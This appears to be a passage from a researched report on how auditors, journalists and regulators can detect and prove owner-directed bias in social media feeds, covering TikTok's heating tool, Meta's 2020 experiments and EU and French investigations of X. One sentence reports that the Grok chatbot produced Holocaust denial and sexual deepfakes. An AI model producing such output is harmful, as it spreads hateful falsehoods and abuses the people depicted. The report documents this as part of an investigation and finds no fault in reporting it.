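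Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with income data, not on a real platform. With 127 cross-checks, the method had a 70% chance of detecting that 32% of the answers about one group were false. TikTok's ten-day delay would produce many differences between its research interface and its website without any intention to mislead, so they go too far when they write that any such difference on a social network would immediately signal intentional manipulation.

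#### Using prior knowledge

Researchers who have no second source can check the platform's replies against a set of cases whose answers they already know, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) propose in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. In moderation, these could be posts that plainly break no rule, so any fair filter must let them through. The auditors have to keep the set private, because the check is useless if the company knows which answers they expect.

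The method assumes that an honest platform gives mostly correct answers, so a platform with a bad moderation system would fail the check even if it answered truthfully. For owner bias, the best prior knowledge is therefore about what the system has actually done. If researchers have found 40 posts that users couldn't see, they can include those posts in their queries and count how many the platform says were visible.

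### Meta's experiments in 2020

An honest audit can give a misleading result if the system changes during the study. Before the 2020 American presidential election, Meta agreed to let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that randomly gave some users a chronological feed for three months from late September and left others with the usual ranked feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

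After the vote, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about election fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that these changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which was the experiment's comparison. The ranked feed may therefore have looked better than it normally was.

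Suppose that untrustworthy posts normally make up 4% of the ranked feed and 3% of the chronological one. If emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share to 2%, an experiment run while they are in force will find a higher share in the chronological feed, although the ranked feed usually has the higher share.

Guess and colleagues replied that their paper had already warned that a different algorithm or period might have produced different results. They have a point about the experiment, which assigned feeds at random, so the comparison is sound for the system that Facebook ran in those months. But Bagchi and colleagues are right that many readers would assume the result applied to Facebook's ordinary ranking, and a general warning does little to help readers who don't know that the ranking changed halfway through. The finding about attitudes is harder to judge, because nobody knows how the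 usual ranked feed would have affected people during those weeks.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite the dispute, along with faulty data that Meta gave researchers in its Social Science One programme, as examples of platforms behaving differently during audits. Both cases may have had that effect, but neither shows that a platform intended to deceive auditors. The emergency changes had an obvious purpose unrelated to the experiment.

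Independent recordings of the ranked feed from before, during and after the experiment could have revealed the change at the time. In a study of owner bias, researchers should start recording before they tell the company about the project and continue for some months after it ends. If the owner's share of the recorded feeds falls when the official study begins and recovers when it ends, while the shares of comparable accounts stay level, the official results probably don't describe the feed that users normally get.

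## Finding evidence of who ordered a change and why

Independent recordings can show that the owner's posts began taking up more of the feed on a particular day, and sometimes that users' behaviour doesn't explain the increase, but they can't show who or what caused it. The owner could have asked for the change, an employee could have made it to please him, or the ranking model could have drifted by itself, and all three could produce the same feed.

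A rule from probability theory shows why more recordings don't help:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if someone ordered the boost / chance of the evidence if nobody did)

Suppose a researcher finds an unexplained boost and estimates a 20% chance that someone ordered it, or odds of 1 to 4. If an accidental boost would have produced the same recordings, recording another million posts won't change those odds. But finding a message that asks for the boost would raise them. If such a message is 50 times as likely to turn up when someone ordered the boost as when nobody did, the odds become 50 to 4, or a chance of about 93%.

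Outside measurements come closest to showing intent when no model would learn the pattern without human instruction. In 2023, X delayed links to certain sites. Someone probably had to enter those sites' names by hand, but the timings couldn't show who did it or who ordered it.

### Records from inside the company

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change records | Who wrote and approved a change, and when | The engineer may have acted on a spoken order, and the description may be bland |
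| Internal messages | Who asked for the change and what reason they gave | A leaked excerpt may leave out the reply that rejected the idea |
| Testimony | Spoken orders, and what staff understood them to mean | Witnesses forget, repeat rumours or hold grudges |
| Experiment results | What managers knew about the effect before they released the change | A change that helps the owner may have had another purpose |

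Experiment results can help show why a company changed its ranking. Suppose a company tests a new ranking rule on 1% of users. In that group, views of the owner's posts double, but people spend 2% less time in the app and hide more posts. A company that ranks for engagement would normally drop the rule. If managers release it anyway, engagement doesn't explain their decision, and the test results show that they knew whom it would help. They may still have had a legitimate reason, such as reducing spam, so the researcher also needs the messages in which they discussed the results. Twitter's code collected separate statistics on Musk's posts until 2023, so the company may well have had results of this kind.

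An owner may never need to order a change. Employees who have seen a colleague lose his job over the owner's falling numbers can guess what the owner wants. The change record would then name an engineer, and no message from the owner would exist, even though the bias served him. In such cases, looking for evidence of how managers rewarded or punished people is more useful than searching for a written instruction.

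### How much to believe an insider

Outsiders usually get such records from a current or former employee, and the first thing to find out is what that person was in a position to know. Someone who wrote the code is a better witness than someone who heard about it secondhand. The former Twitter employees who commented on Fortune's test accounts in 2024, for example, gave an expert opinion rather than an account of something they had witnessed.

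Documents help because a reporter can check them against known dates, names and software. A genuine document can still describe a plan that nobody carried out, so it is worth asking for the whole thread and for evidence that the change went live.

Corroboration counts only if the sources are independent. Three anonymous sources who all heard about a meeting from the same colleague count as one. Suppose the odds that an accusation is true start at 1 to 4, and an insider's account is five times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. One account raises the probability to 56% (odds of 5 to 4), and a second independent one raises it to 86% (25 to 4). If the second person only repeats what the first one told them, the probability stays at 56%.

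A source's motive is the easiest thing to attack and probably the least informative. A fired engineer may want revenge, but that is a reason to check the account rather than discard it, and the company has its own motive to deny the account. An account is more believable when it includes details that don't help the accuser. For example, JT Meng, who described Amazon's "search seeding", also said that Amazon had stopped it by the time he left. Anonymity should not count heavily against a source either. According to Open Terms Archive, ByteDance confirmed that its employees had accessed journalists' data during an internal investigation, so TikTok staff who talk to reporters have good reason to hide their names.

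### TikTok's heating tool

Insiders can also reveal a tool that outsiders didn't know to look for. In January 2023, Emily Baker-White described one in the Forbes article *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral*, citing six current and former employees and internal documents. Staff could "heat" a video by pushing it into "For You" feeds until it reached a set number of views. TikTok used heating partly to court influencers and brands by raising their view counts, and it did not label the videos. Some employees had broken company rules by heating their own accounts or those of people close to them.

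According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for around 1% to 2% of daily views. TikTok replied that it promoted some videos to diversify what people see and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said that only a few people, based in the United States, could approve videos for promotion there, and that these videos made up about 0.002% of videos in "For You" feeds. Both figures could be true if TikTok's is a share of distinct videos and the document's is a share of views. Heated videos would then have had 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video (1% / 0.002% = 500). The figures may also cover different countries or years.

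No published audit had identified the heating tool. If the internal figure was right, an audit that recorded 10,000 videos would have captured 100 to 200 heated ones, but the auditors could not have told them apart, from the recordings alone, from videos that had gone viral without help. A researcher who already had a list of heated videos could have tested whether they reached more people than their early likes and watch times predicted.

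The report does well on nearly every criterion. The sources worked at the company, documents supported their accounts, and TikTok confirmed that staff promoted videos by hand, leaving only the scale and purpose in dispute. The heating tool also served a business interest, while TikTok's public explanations of "For You" had stressed users' own behaviour. This evidence comes close to showing owner-directed bias in the form of commercial favouritism. It is much weaker evidence that ByteDance used heating for political ends, because the tool's ability to promote a government's favourite videos does not prove that anyone used it that way.

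### What the European Commission can compel

Journalists need someone willing to talk, while the European Commission can demand records from a company under the DSA and fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

| Power | What it could produce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Change records, messages and test results | The company searches its own files |
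| Explanation of algorithms | How the system works and how the company tests it | The company's own staff do the explaining |
| Interview | Testimony from current or former employees | People can refuse |
| Inspection | Files, and answers from staff on the premises | The engineers may work outside the EU |
| Order to preserve documents | Records that the company might otherwise delete | It can't bring back what has already gone |

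The Commission could use these powers to establish intent, but it may never need to, because the DSA allows fines for negligence as well as for deliberate breaches. If X failed to assess the risk that its ranking distorts elections, the Commission can penalise it without finding out whether anybody wanted the distortion.

The European Commission had to establish who was responsible for X before it issued the December 2025 fine over transparency. X argued that only its Irish subsidiary provides the service in Europe, but *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) rejects this and names Musk personally among those responsible. The evidence includes the chain of ownership, company filings, an American court order and X's statement that "Elon Musk ultimately controls X Holdings Corp." It also includes posts in which Musk announced changes to the blue checkmarks and defended the end of free data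 access.

These posts are good evidence that Musk took part in particular decisions, because he wrote them himself at the time. But they are about checkmarks and data, not ranking. The rest of the evidence shows only that Musk could have ordered a change to the recommender system, which hardly anyone doubts.

### The Commission's case on X's recommender system

The case began when X missed the 28 August 2023 deadline for its first assessment of systemic risks. The Commission therefore sent it questions about elections and civic discourse on 5 September, and X delivered the assessment nine days later. On 18 December the Commission opened formal proceedings, which covered X's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and the transparency duties it was later fined for breaching.

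The investigation came closest to owner bias in January 2025, after Musk had endorsed the AfD. *EU steps up probe into Musk's X, days ahead of Trump inauguration* reports that the Commission was assessing whether X's algorithms boost a single narrative and "shadow-ban" other views. On 17 January it took three steps, which EU Reporter's *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X in the ongoing proceedings* describes:

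- X had to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and any recent changes by 15 February.
- X had to preserve documents about future changes to the system from 17 January to 31 December 2025, unless the investigation ended sooner.
- X had to give the Commission access to some of its commercial data interfaces, so that officials could study moderation and how accounts' posts go viral.

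The order to preserve documents covered only future changes, so it would not have protected records of a boost in the summer of 2024. The demand for documents on "recent changes" might have covered those records, depending on how far back it went. The Commission moved faster with TikTok after the Romanian election. On 5 December 2024 it ordered the company to preserve documents, and it opened proceedings 12 days later. It also planned inspections and an analysis of TikTok's algorithms, according to eucrim.

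The December 2025 decision left the question about X's ranking open. In January 2026 the Commission extended the investigation, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, the extension includes the effect of X's announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system. The switch makes the investigation harder because evidence about the old system may not apply to the new one, and officials could not rule out bias in the old system by finding none in its replacement.

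The European Commission's list of enforcement steps, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no preliminary findings on X's recommender system, nearly three years after the case began. The lack of published findings isn't evidence for or against X. In *Parliamentary question*, Virkkunen replied for the Commission that it can't comment on the findings of ongoing investigations because they are confidential.

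The Commission did issue preliminary findings about another feed that day. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps showing someone more of what they have watched, including videos about sadness or body image. In it, the Commission alleges harm to users' mental health but doesn't accuse TikTok of favouring its owner.

#### What yearly audits add

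The DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. X submitted audit reports in September 2024 and September 2025. Auditors can enter the company's premises, question its staff and examine data that researchers never see, so they could check whether the published code matches the system X runs.

Auditors probably won't find owner bias unless they look for it. Their job is to judge whether the company meets its duties under the DSA, and no article explicitly says that a platform must not favour its owner. An auditor might confirm that X explains the main parameters of its ranking and has a procedure for assessing risks, yet never ask whether one account has a multiplier. A boost that lasts three weeks could also fall between the auditor's tests. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and it can remove confidential information from the audit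 report before publishing it.

A more useful audit would check the account-level multipliers and scores that a vetted researcher would request. Even then, a favourable audit would not be conclusive. X cited an independent audit's conclusions in defence of its advertising library, but the Commission still found that the library broke the law.

### The French criminal investigation

Criminal investigators can search offices and question witnesses. French investigators have been examining X's algorithm since early 2025. The Paris prosecutor's office (2025) received two reports on 12 January 2025, from a member of parliament and a senior official at a public institution, alleging that someone had used the algorithm for foreign interference.

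*Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the complaint by the member of parliament, Eric Bothorel, about unclear reasons for algorithm changes and "personal interventions from Elon Musk in the management of his platform". His complaint comes close to alleging owner-directed bias. The official's complaint described a major change to the algorithm and a surge of hateful posts, and such a surge needs the same checks as any other skew.

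The prosecutor's office handed the investigation to the gendarmerie, a national police force, on 9 July 2025, after doing its own checks and receiving contributions from French researchers and public institutions. The office has not published the researchers' evidence, so outsiders can't judge how strong it was.

#### The offence that concerns the algorithm

The most relevant charge is "falsification" of the functioning of an automated data-processing system by an organised group, which the prosecutor first called "alteration". It comes from French computer-crime law. A company normally has the right to change its own software, so prosecutors would presumably have to explain what makes a change to X's ranking a falsification. A departure from stated policy might be part of their answer. A second charge from 2025, fraudulent extraction of data, concerns how someone obtained data rather than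 how X ranks posts.

Investigators added separate offences connected with Grok after the chatbot produced Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. The case also includes alleged complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images. Much of the evidence about Grok is public, because people saw its posts and pictures, while the evidence about ranking is mostly inside X. Judges could therefore find against Musk on Grok without learning whether X's feed favours him.

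#### From the search to the investigating judges

X denied the accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation politically motivated. According to Hendrix, the company said that French authorities had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts, and that it had not complied. It also questioned the motives of the researchers it said would examine the algorithm. If X described the request accurately, it had a fair point about the data on posts, since a test of ranking doesn't need every post by every user. Its objection to the researchers is weaker, because a court could appoint other experts. X's refusal to give access leaves its denial unchecked, though it isn't evidence of guilt.

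On 3 February 2026, police searched X's French offices. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and called employees as witnesses the same week. X called the search "staged", and Musk called it a "political attack". *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) reports that Musk did not appear in April and that prosecutors said the investigation would continue. His absence shows little about ranking. Employees' testimony might be more useful than his would have been, if any of them had worked on the algorithm or received orders about it.

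On 6 May the prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. It asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and xAI) under formal investigation, according to the Paris prosecutor's office (2026). This step comes before any trial. If the people summoned do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

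The judges had apparently not taken that step by late August. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who leads the cybercrime section of the prosecutor's office, was still calling for it in a book due out on 2 September. Publishing a book about an open case gives X something to cite when it calls the investigation political, but it doesn't weaken the evidence.

Godard (2026), in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*, relays unconfirmed press reports that magistrates may try to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences instead of a host. A host is legally protected only while it plays no active role in selecting content, so evidence about ranking could also matter to that case.

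The investigators' main practical problem is probably reaching evidence held abroad. A search in Paris can turn up messages sent to French staff, but the ranking engineers and their change records may well be in the United States. CP24's *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026) mentions a report that American justice officials had refused to help the French investigators, which Musk welcomed.

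### Who can inspect TikTok's American algorithm

The software company Oracle is the inspector for TikTok's American joint venture. According to Open Terms Archive, Oracle can audit what the algorithm does but can't change it alone or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. The joint venture will retrain the algorithm on American users' data, but ByteDance still owns the underlying technology.

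This arrangement addresses the older suspicion that the Chinese government might influence the feed through ByteDance. Oracle could presumably detect a suspicious update, though it would need its partners' agreement to act on it. The arrangement is a poor answer to the newer suspicion that the American investors might tilt the feed towards Trump, because Oracle, which would do the checking, is one of those investors. Oracle might check honestly, but outsiders cannot confirm that it does.

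Outsiders know the main ownership shares, and they can record feeds, collect donated viewing histories and follow public view counts. Many details of how the partners govern the algorithm remain private, and Senator Ed Markey complained that the White House had provided "virtually no details about this agreement". Data researchers obtain under the DSA would not supply those details, because the European app does not belong to the joint venture and its algorithm may now behave differently from the US one.

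The investigation that California announced in January 2026 could reveal more if the state obtains internal records. The most useful would be the change log from the weeks around the sale, the results of any tests on political videos and Oracle's audit reports. If the log showed no relevant change before views fell on 25 January, and server records confirmed the power cut, this evidence would support TikTok's explanation much more strongly than public view counts alone can.
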